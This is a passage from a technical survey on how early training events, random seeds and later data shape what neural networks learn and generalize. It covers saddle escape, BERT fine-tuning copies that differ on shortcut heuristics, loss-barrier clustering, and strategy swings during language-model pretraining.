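Early alignment can have permanent effects. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a dataset of three points, roughly $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which form a V. Two neurons can fit it. But the data have only one direction for neurons to align with, so all the active neurons with positive outgoing weights turn the same way and from then on act like a single neuron. Adding a neuron with a negative outgoing weight would increase the loss. However many neurons the network has, it never fits the points and instead learns the best straight line, which is nearly flat at a height of about 2/3.

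So an event early in training can permanently rule out good solutions. But forking this network would not reveal a point at which its predictions become fixed, because below the threshold every initialization leads to the same line. In this example the data determine what becomes fixed early, whereas in the fork experiments chance did.

The result may also not extend far beyond these conditions. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that the approximation holds only while the outputs are small, and describes the extension to networks with more than two layers as wide open.

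### Leaving a saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. A deep network whose weights are all zero is at a saddle, and a network with small initial weights starts close to that point. The loss then stays nearly constant until the network moves away from the saddle.

The simplest setting is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear. With two layers, the connection to the ball on the ridge is direct. Let the network compute $W_2 W_1 x$, and let $M$ be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$ at zero. Let $s$ be the largest singular value of $M$, with unit vectors $u$ and $v$ such that $Mv = su$ and $M^{\top}u = sv$. Near the saddle, gradient flow gives

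$$\frac{d}{dt}(W_1 v) = s\,W_2^{\top}u, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(W_2^{\top}u) = s\,W_1 v$$

The sum $z = W_1v + W_2^{\top}u$ therefore obeys $dz/dt = sz$. It has one entry for each hidden neuron, and every entry follows the ridge equation with $\lambda = s$ and no noise. The initial weights determine the direction of $z$, and the instability makes $z$ grow without changing that direction.

However, the direction of $z$ does not affect the function the network learns. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, proved a version of this for networks of any depth. As the initial weights shrink toward zero, the network leaves the saddle along the same path as a network with one neuron per layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden neurons. This rotation depends on the initial weights but does not change the output. The theorem assumes that the largest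 singular value is unique. Its result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three layers, but Jacot and colleagues could guarantee a probability of only one half for deeper networks.

Here the data determine the function the network learns, but its rotation depends on chance. Two such networks could behave identically and still have a high barrier between them, because opposite rotations would cancel at the midpoint, as in the earlier absolute-value example.

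Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added SGD noise. They assumed that the layers stay balanced in size and aligned with the patterns in the data. Each pattern, or mode, then has its own equation. Without noise, the strength $w$ of a mode in a two-layer network follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2(s - w)\,w$$

where $s$ is now the mode's target strength. A mode that starts at 0.001 reaches half its target after 1.9 units of time if $s = 2$, and after 3.5 if $s = 1$, so the network learns strong patterns first. The variance that SGD adds to $w$ per unit of time is

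$$8\,\frac{\eta}{b}\,(s-w)^2 w^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ the batch size. This is zero before the network has begun to learn the mode and again when it has finished, and it peaks halfway. So the constant noise in the one-variable model exaggerates the role of chance very close to this kind of saddle.

In experiments by Corlouer and colleagues, noise typically slowed learning but did not change the order in which the network learned the modes. If the labels contain no random errors, the equations also predict that every run ends with each mode at exactly its target strength. The experimental results matched the equations qualitatively even when the layers were not balanced or aligned.

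Recent theory also covers some nonlinear networks. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analyze networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, trained by gradient flow. They prove that the time to escape the saddle depends on the number $r$ of layers with small initial weights, and that total depth changes it only by a constant factor. With initial weights of size $\varepsilon$, the time is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \ge 3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 4.6 when $r = 2$ and 10,000 when $r = 4$. If the target combines several features, the network begins to learn all of them together, in proportions that the data fix in advance.

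These results concern the first escape. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that a deep linear network with tiny initial weights then moves through a sequence of saddles, learning a more complex function after each one. They could not prove it, partly because the network might approach the next saddle from a direction that leaves it stuck there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) aims to describe every saddle and jump in a more restricted kind of network. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists the full sequence for deeper networks in general as an open problem.

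### Races between two pathways

A critical learning period is a stage early in development when a temporary disturbance has permanent effects. If a kitten has one eye covered during such a period, it can permanently lose vision in that eye. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced this effect in a deep linear network with two parallel pathways, A and B, whose outputs are added together.

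Each pathway can contribute to each mode of the data, and the two contributions together must reach the mode's target strength. Suppose that all the layers in pathway A have strength $q_a$ for some mode and those in B have strength $q_b$. With $D$ layers, the pathways contribute $q_a^D$ and $q_b^D$. Both learn from the same remaining error, so the equations of Kleinman and colleagues reduce to

$$\frac{dq_a}{dq_b} = \left(\frac{q_a}{q_b}\right)^{D-1}$$

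The effect of a head start therefore depends on depth. Suppose A has reached $q_a = 0.2$ while B is at $q_b = 0.1$, and the target is 1. With one layer, the difference between them stays at 0.1, and their final contributions to the mode are 55% and 45%. With two layers, their ratio stays at 2, and the contributions are 80% and 20%. With three layers, the difference between $1/q_b$ and $1/q_a$ stays at 5, and the contributions are 99.5% and 0.5%.

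Kleinman and colleagues trained four-layer pathways, A and B, and froze B for 150 epochs. When they froze it at the start, A learned every mode. When they froze it from epoch 400, the pathways had already learned the strongest four modes equally, and freezing affected only the weaker ones. From epoch 750, freezing had almost no effect. So each mode had its own critical period, which ended when the network had learned that mode.

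*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes these critical periods to a defect deliberately introduced in half of the network, for which the other half compensates. Freezing a pathway is an artificial disturbance, unlike SGD noise, but the equation for the competition between pathways has no term for the defect. In a deep network, the same dynamics would therefore amplify an early advantage from random initial weights.

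In every version of this experiment, the whole network learned the same function, and only how the pathways divided it between them differed. To study generalization, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table. Their tables had 100 by 100 entries and rank 5, meaning that five patterns generate the whole table. The network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. Before this task, it trained for some time on a more complex table, of rank 10.

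A three-layer network that switched tasks within about 10,000 epochs, before it had learned many of the first table's patterns, found a simple solution and generalized well. If it switched later, it kept too many patterns and filled in the missing entries less accurately. With 4,000 visible entries, the network found the right structure regardless of what it had learned before. Earlier training affected generalization only when several solutions fit the final data well. This suggests that an early outcome is most likely to have a lasting influence on behaviour that the training data don't determine.

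### When training erases its starting point

Real training takes steps of finite size, and this can undo effects that would last forever under gradient flow. Consider the smallest possible two-layer network, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. Under gradient flow, $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its initial value. The proofs of Boursier and Flammarion rely on a similar law for every neuron. But a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ to $a - \eta g b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta g a$, and the new difference is

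$$(a - \eta g b)^2 - (b - \eta g a)^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(a^2 - b^2)$$

Each small step therefore slightly reduces the initial imbalance. The reduction is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower makes the reduction per step a hundred times smaller.

Das and colleagues used this reasoning to explain their experiments on initialization. They proposed an approximate "clock" for how much of the starting point training has erased. For plain SGD, the clock adds up $\eta^2/b$ over all steps. For weight decay it adds up $\eta$ times the decay strength, and for Adam it adds up $\eta$ alone. At low learning rates, weight decay and Adam therefore erase the starting point much faster than plain SGD does.

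The clocks match the broad pattern in their results. The 26.5-point spread in test accuracy mentioned earlier came from ResNet-9 networks that differed in the scale of their initial weights. The table gives the spread for several recipes, all with a batch size of 128.

| Recipe | Spread in test accuracy across initialization scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 points |
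| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 points |

Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely helped because the SGD clock reached only about 0.012. With weight decay, the spread was 17.4 points at a clock reading of 0.94 and less than one point at 4.7. So a network can fit its training images and still depend on its starting point.

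These experiments used only ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied only the overall scale of the initial weights. The clocks come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues present them as a way to organize the data, not as a theorem about ResNets.

These findings are compatible with the basin being fixed early in training. A good training recipe can remove the effect of the initial scale on accuracy while chance still determines which of many equally accurate basins the network enters.

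Sibling runs, which are forked from the same parent, can agree on a property for two reasons. The property may have become fixed before the fork, or training may erase differences in it wherever they arise. Comparing runs with different parents can separate these explanations, because those runs will also agree if training erases differences but will differ if the property became fixed early by chance.

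## Fine-tuned models that share a start but generalize differently

In the image experiments, siblings gave different answers on individual pictures, but nobody used a diagnostic set to check whether they followed different rules. Researchers have run that check on fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times with different random seeds forks the training run at the end of pretraining.

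Fine-tuning is a slightly imperfect way to fork a training run. A pretrained model usually has no output layer for the new task, so each run adds a small one, often with its own random weights. The training data also change at the fork point. Comparing the runs can therefore show whether pretraining has already fixed how the fine-tuned model will generalize, but not when in a single run this happens.

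### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the output layer, which holds about 2,300 of the network's 110 million weights.

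On ordinary test pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set that targets three shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap shortcut looks only for shared words, so it wrongly answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model using the subsequence shortcut treats any unbroken run of words from the first sentence as entailed, and one using the constituent shortcut does the same for any complete grammatical unit in that sentence. MNLI contains few examples that contradict these shortcuts, so a model can rely on them and still do well on ordinary pairs.

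The table gives the copies' accuracy on pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
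| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The set has about 1,000 examples of each narrower type, such as swapped subjects and objects. With that many, chance in the choice of examples would make the scores of equally good copies vary by only a point or two. But on the swapped pairs, the standard deviation between copies was 17 points. Chance during fine-tuning therefore still had a large effect on how a copy handled these sentences, although it had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

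The commitment fraction from the previous section was below 1 for this behaviour at the end of pretraining. We can't calculate it from a single parent, because it also depends on how much the behaviour would vary across pretraining runs. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating pretraining as well would increase the variation.

The training recipe also affects generalization. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT models of the same size with two training programs. Accuracy on MNLI was about 84% with both, but average accuracy on HANS, including pairs for which the shortcuts work, was 54% with one program and 69% with the other. Larger models generally did better on HANS, and longer fine-tuning helped even when it barely changed accuracy on MNLI. The range that McCoy and colleagues found therefore describes only one model trained with one recipe.

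### The convexity gap

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive low points, and that chance determines which one a copy reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea on the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They first took the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the models' weights. The best models were well connected to one another, and so were the worst, but loss barriers tended to separate the two groups.

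To sort all 100 models, they needed a distance between each pair. The usual barrier compares the loss on the line only with the loss at the two ends, so it can miss a ridge in the middle. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The line never rises above its ends, so the barrier is zero, but a ridge 0.1 high separates the two dips. The convexity gap takes such ridges into account. If $B(u,v)$ is the loss barrier between two points, measured against the weighted average of the ends, then the convexity gap is the highest barrier on any part of the line:

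$$CG(w_1,w_2)=\max_{u,v \text{ on the line from } w_1 \text{ to } w_2} B(u,v)$$

In the example, the largest value comes from the stretch between the two dips, so the gap is 0.1.

Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models as follows.

1. For each pair of models, measure the loss at intervals of one tenth along the line between them, on 512 ordinary MNLI examples.
2. Calculate the convexity gap for every pair.
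3. Apply spectral clustering, a method that groups items with small distances between them.

The method clusters the models without using HANS, the diagnostic set, so any match between the clusters and the models' behaviour on HANS is not a product of the clustering.

### Two clusters and their shortcuts

The models fell into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
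|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on lexical-overlap pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Models in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to grammar and handle word order better. But this sensitivity also makes them more likely to wrongly accept that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept", because the second sentence is a complete clause of the first.

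The clusters account for only part of the variation in behaviour. With 12% of the models in one cluster and a difference of 20.5 points between the means, the variance between clusters is

$$0.12\times 0.88\times 20.5^2\approx 44$$

The average variance within clusters is about 108, so cluster membership explains roughly 44/152, or 29%, of the variance on lexical-overlap pairs. Even if a model's cluster were fixed at the start of fine-tuning, most of the variation in accuracy on these pairs could still be undetermined at that point. Juneja and colleagues also note that behaviour changes gradually, since models near the edge of the better cluster act a little more like those in the other.

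One objection is that the smaller cluster might just contain worse models. Its ordinary accuracy is only half a point lower, but accuracy varies so little within a cluster that this gap is 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster, compared with only 1.9 for the gap on lexical-overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues reply that the best model in the smaller cluster stands out more clearly on HANS than on ordinary pairs. A better argument is that models that resist the constituent shortcut tend to fall in the smaller cluster. If the models in that cluster were just worse overall, we would not expect them to resist the shortcut better.

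Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters in 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words. The evidence about strategy is weaker here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' mean scores were 0.436 and 0.424 on the diagnostic set, and 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary questions. Relative to the usual variation, the difference on ordinary questions is much larger. They accept that sensitivity to word order may not be what distinguishes these clusters.

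On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 was separated from the rest and did better on sentences from unfamiliar sources. All 48 runs appear to have started with the same output-layer weights, so the data order alone was probably enough to separate this one from the others. One outlier is too little evidence to say much about strategies.

### When the split disappears

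The split also depends on pretraining. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different method. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, and the models did better on lexical-overlap pairs. Longer pretraining may reduce the number of strategies that fine-tuning can produce, but the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

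The clusters of BERT models also mostly disappeared when the experimenters trained only the new output layer first, then the whole network. Training this layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should reach nearly the same output layer before the rest of the network changes. This suggests that the output layer's random initialization causes much of the split on MNLI. To isolate the effect of data order, a researcher should therefore start all the siblings with the same output layer.

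The barrier may also not be the feature that matters. Grouping the models by the distance between their weights worked about as well as grouping them by the convexity gap, and Juneja and colleagues consider the possibility that distance determines the strategy. They also looked for a reordering of the neurons that would align the models and found none, but such searches can miss other symmetries of a transformer.

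### Central models and borderline models

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether those in the worse cluster just needed more training. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre with more training, but some of the worse models near the boundary moved toward the better cluster. They conclude that the basins trap some runs, and that it may be possible to predict a model's final shortcut early in fine-tuning.

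This resembles the ball on the ridge in the previous section, but the experiment followed each run along only one path. A model that stayed near the centre may have been certain to stay there, or different noise might have moved it out. Clustering the finished runs also can't show when a run became committed, because it uses only where the runs ended.

Forking runs during fine-tuning could show whether a model's position in a cluster is a good measure of its commitment to that cluster. At each stage, the experimenter would fork several central and borderline models and count how many of the children end in each cluster. Position would be a good measure if nearly all the children of a central model stayed in its cluster and the children of borderline models split between the two. The experimenter would also need to run the diagnostic test on the children, since the cluster explains less than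 a third of the variance on lexical-overlap pairs.

### Whether a barrier implies a different mechanism

Juneja and colleagues compared strategies by accuracy on diagnostic sets. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, propose a more general definition. They describe each picture by independent attributes, such as the object's shape and the background, and ask which of these a network ignores. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D_{i\to a}$ the same dataset with attribute $i$ set to the value $a$ in every picture. A network with weights $w$ is invariant to the attribute if randomizing it leaves the average loss unchanged:

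$$L(w;D)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[L(w;D_{i\to a})\big]$$

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. For example, a network that recognizes cows by their shape differs from one that recognizes them by the grass behind them, even if both label every training picture correctly. Two networks could count as similar just because the experimenter didn't test the attribute on which they differ.

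Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if there is a barrier between them that no symmetry can remove. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer in a simplified setting. To test larger networks, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, and networks trained without it did not. Every straight line between the two kinds of network had a barrier, even after the neurons were matched, but simple curved paths had none.

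That result shows that networks built to use different mechanisms had a barrier between them. The conjecture is the converse, that networks with a barrier between them use different mechanisms, and the fine-tuning experiments test it better. The researchers took a network that relied on the box and continued training it on pictures without the box. With a low learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the fine-tuned network became insensitive to the box.

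They also tried to create this change deliberately. Their method adds a loss term that raises a barrier between the new network and its parent. A second term trains the network to respond the same way to pictures of the same class, with or without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning for ResNet-18 networks that had seen the box in 60% of their original training pictures. Both methods used 2,500 pictures without the box.

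| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | Fine-tuning with the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, picture replaced | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on pictures without the box but still based its predictions on the box when there was one. The new method removed that reliance. Both added terms were necessary for good results, but the second directly trains for the desired invariance, so the table only partly supports a link between barriers and mechanisms.

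No one has tested the conjecture on the early-forked siblings from the image experiments, which had large barriers between them even though they weren't designed to use different cues. Their outputs and representations differed, but this does not show that they were invariant to different attributes. The condition about symmetries also makes the conjecture hard to refute, because any search for symmetries could have missed one.

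### Different rules without a barrier

The converse would be more useful for dating commitment. If networks with no barrier between them always used the same mechanism, then a strategy would be fixed as soon as the basin was. This is false in general, and a linear model with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their common value. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. Any weighted average of the two outputs

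$$\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2$$

which is also correct on every training example, so there is no barrier. But for a new input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mainly theoretical. They expect networks with different mechanisms to be linearly connected only if the mechanisms are about equally complex. If so, a zero barrier might rule out a large difference, such as one between using a simple box and recognizing an object's shape, but two equally simple shortcuts could share a basin. The BERT models' accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs also varied widely even within the larger cluster, which is another reason for caution. Some of those models may follow the same rule more consistently than others, but a user would still see different behaviour.

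### Vision models that share a basin

For image classifiers, pretraining seems to fix the basin more firmly. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Two runs from the same pretrained network had no barrier between them, made similar mistakes and had similar internal features. On clip art, the distance between their final weights was 178, compared with 822 for two runs that started from random weights. Runs without pretraining had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights, as image classifiers forked early in training usually do.

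Juneja and colleagues contrast their findings with these. They suggest that image classifiers may rely mostly on local textures and curves, while understanding a sentence requires a structure that covers all of it. But the number of runs could explain part of the contrast. Two of the 100 BERT models picked at random have only a 21% chance of belonging to different clusters. For the grammar task, with one outlier in 48, the chance is 4%. Neyshabur and colleagues report their main comparisons for pairs of runs, which could easily miss a rare second basin. They also did not use a diagnostic set to test whether runs in the shared basin follow the same rule.

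Much larger numbers of runs do show that image classifiers trained with different seeds are almost equally good on ordinary data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* separates real differences in quality from luck on a particular test set. If each run made its mistakes on different images independently, the variances for the individual images would simply add up, and any variance beyond that must come from real differences between runs. Let $E$ be a run's error rate on $n$ test images, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the run gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated variance in true error is

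$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(E)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right)$$

where the variances are taken over many runs.

Among fully trained networks on CIFAR-10, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but true accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was also about 0.03 points. The paper therefore describes this variance as harmless on the training distribution. But on three sets of unusual images, the true accuracy of the same ImageNet networks had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.26 points. The networks that did best on sketches were not reliably better on photographs of objects in unusual settings, so the networks did not differ only in overall quality.

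A quarter of a point is still small compared with the 12-point standard deviation of the BERT models on lexical-overlap pairs. One likely reason is that HANS isolates sentences on which a shortcut and the correct rule disagree, while a collection of sketches mixes many kinds of difficulty. A small spread on unusual images is therefore weak evidence that networks follow the same rule. Model size also matters. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs per model on a paraphrase task, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the standard BERT and 2.08 for a larger version, so even ordinary accuracy is not always stable.

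### Rules that change late in training

Competing rules are easier to see in models trained from scratch on artificial language. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the right answer to every question in training. On the diagnostic set, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100%, while one that follows the first-verb rule scores 0%.

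The researchers trained models from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. All the models reached 100% on ordinary questions, but the accuracy of many kept changing on the diagnostic set. To measure this instability, the researchers tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive tests. Runs with stable accuracy ended near 100% or near 0%. With some mixtures, some stable runs ended near 100% and others near 0%, so the seed determined which rule they learned.

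The data affected both which rule the models learned and how stable training was. Besides questions, the models had to copy statements. When most of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, models tended to learn the grammatical rule. When most had their extra clauses at the end, models tended to learn the first-verb rule. Mixing the two kinds of statement made more runs unstable. When the statements with a middle clause had fewer than five sentence structures, models memorized familiar patterns. With 5 to 20 structures, training was often unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably learned the grammatical rule.

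Qin and colleagues count a run as committed to a rule when it applies the rule almost everywhere. Commitment in a fork experiment means something different, because a run can follow a rule consistently for a while and then drop it. In their runs on the original dataset, every model scored 0% on the diagnostic set when its training loss levelled off. Despite this early agreement, the seeds later diverged as accuracy rose in many runs, often with large swings. Some runs were still unstable at the end of training, even though the learning rate had been falling.

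Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split between success and failure. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the distribution of accuracy across runs had two peaks, one for runs that had learned a method that works on longer numbers and one for runs that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

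They also ran an experiment closer to a fork, with the language model Qwen2.5. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around that level or higher. This is evidence that chance can determine whether a model recovers a skill, but weaker evidence that it determines which of several rules a model learns when all fit the training data equally well. The random layers also make the copies differ much more at the start than ordinary siblings do.

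The timing can vary between seeds too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random initializations for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs. Since each run had its own initialization, these results can't show whether a particular run's timing was determined before the ability appeared.

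None of these seed studies forks its runs partway through training and tests the resulting copies on a diagnostic set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* includes a partial version for image classifiers, which multiplies one weight by 1.001 at different points in training. Earlier changes led to more disagreement on ordinary test images, but the experiment did not test whether the models had learned different rules. The grammar models would suit a full version well. They all follow the first-verb rule when their training loss levels off, so forking them at that point would show whether their weights already determine their later differences or whether those differences depend on noise later in training.

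## Whether generalization becomes fixed in language model pretraining

Some of the small grammar models in the previous section changed rules long after their training loss had levelled off. Wen and colleagues found similar changes in OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of much larger language models whose developers release the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. A model's strategy on some problems can still reverse after trillions of tokens of text.

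### Tests that set a pattern against the task

Each of their tests gives the model a prompt in which a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers. The "answer+1" test is the counting example described earlier, but with 32 solved problems, so a model that continues the count answers 33.

| Test | Example | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Every solved equation has the answer 83, but the next one does not | 83 | 16 |
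| Flipped labels | The solved examples label good film reviews "negative" | "Positive" for a good review | "Negative" |
| Surprising claims | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | False, because it sounds false | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | The ball costs 10 cents | The ball costs 5 cents |
| Personas | About 100 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure | Treats the facts as unrelated | Infers who the person is |

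In most of the tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as an error.

On the answer+1 test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each of those intervals is less than 1% of the training up to that point. Similar swings occurred in other tests. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the same model was about 90% accurate at naming Hitler from the minor facts, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, where "mode" means a way of answering, not a low point of the loss.

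The 7-billion-parameter model more often stayed with the pattern, and it scored near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining. Larger models followed the real task more often, but less steadily.

Too little training can't explain the swings, because the models had been trained on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of text for their size. A planned change in the training data can't explain them either, because Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the stage in which the data were randomly shuffled.

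### Ruling out simpler explanations

The same models had stable scores on ten standard datasets without a misleading pattern, so not all test scores fluctuate this much.

Another is that accuracy exaggerates small changes, since an answer switches from wrong to right as soon as its probability passes that of its rival. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and this swung too. However, that measure can exaggerate as well. Suppose the two answers share all the probability, and let $m$ be the difference between their log-probabilities. Then

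$$P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{incorrect}) = \tanh(m/2)$$

If $m$ falls from 2 to −2, the measure falls from 0.76 to −0.76. The answer+1 problems are all built alike, so a moderate shift in the balance between counting and subtracting could change nearly all the answers together. The model therefore probably kept both abilities through the collapse to 0%, with the prompt now bringing out counting, rather than forgetting how to subtract, although users see changed behaviour either way.

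A third possibility is that training makes the weights bounce around from step to step. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one step on random text. The answer probabilities barely moved, even at a high learning rate. This rules out jitter between one step and the next, but not a slower drift over the many steps it takes to train on 20 billion tokens. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints taken along the swings reduced the problem but did not remove it. Averaging should cancel an oscillation around a fixed point, so oscillation may account for part of the effect.

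Wen and colleagues favour the explanation that general methods compete for the network's limited capacity with shallow methods it learned early, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which win.

### Continuing one checkpoint on different data

They tested this idea by, in effect, forking the training run. They took one intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model and continued its pretraining on three selections of text. The first was a random sample. The second came from parts of the original data that had favoured pattern-matching on the answer+1 test when the model first trained on them, and the third came from parts that had favoured generalization.

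The model kept switching strategies when trained on the random sample, but its behaviour settled in the intended direction when trained on each of the selected datasets. So the checkpoint's weights had not fixed the model's strategy, and the content of later training text could determine it.

Forks that differ only in data order test the effect of chance, but here the experimenters deliberately changed the data. This could change even a fully fixed strategy. For example, every sibling run trained on ordinary text might end up subtracting, while one trained on pattern-heavy text ends up counting.

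The copy trained on random text is more relevant to the role of chance. A language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so a new shuffle also changes which text it has trained on most recently. If recent text controls the strategy, siblings with different shuffles will switch at different times, and their final strategies will depend on the text they trained on last. The commitment fraction would then stay close to zero until almost the end of training, as it does in the one-variable model when differences shrink.

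Two random samples of 20 billion tokens should be nearly identical in composition, so it isn't clear why random text would cause such large swings. Perhaps the model is so evenly balanced between two strategies that slight differences in the data are enough to switch it. Continuing one checkpoint on several random shuffles of the data would help to settle this. If the runs switched at the same moments, the cause would have to be something they share, such as their weights at the fork or the learning rate schedule. Switches at different moments would mean that the data order was the cause.

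The data-selection experiment was small and preliminary. Wen and colleagues used only the answer+1 test, both to choose the data and to judge the result, so it is good evidence that content affects this behaviour but only weak evidence about generalization more broadly. The test's prompt is also artificial, and a model that continues a count of 32 answers may not take shortcuts in other settings.

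Different behaviours also switch at different times. When Wen and colleagues flipped the labels on two sets of film reviews, the model's scores on the two sets correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. The correlation was near zero between sentiment and topic classification, and strong only between reworded versions of the same dataset. Correlations were higher in larger models, but a network doesn't seem to have a single setting for how well it generalizes, so each behaviour may become fixed at its own time.

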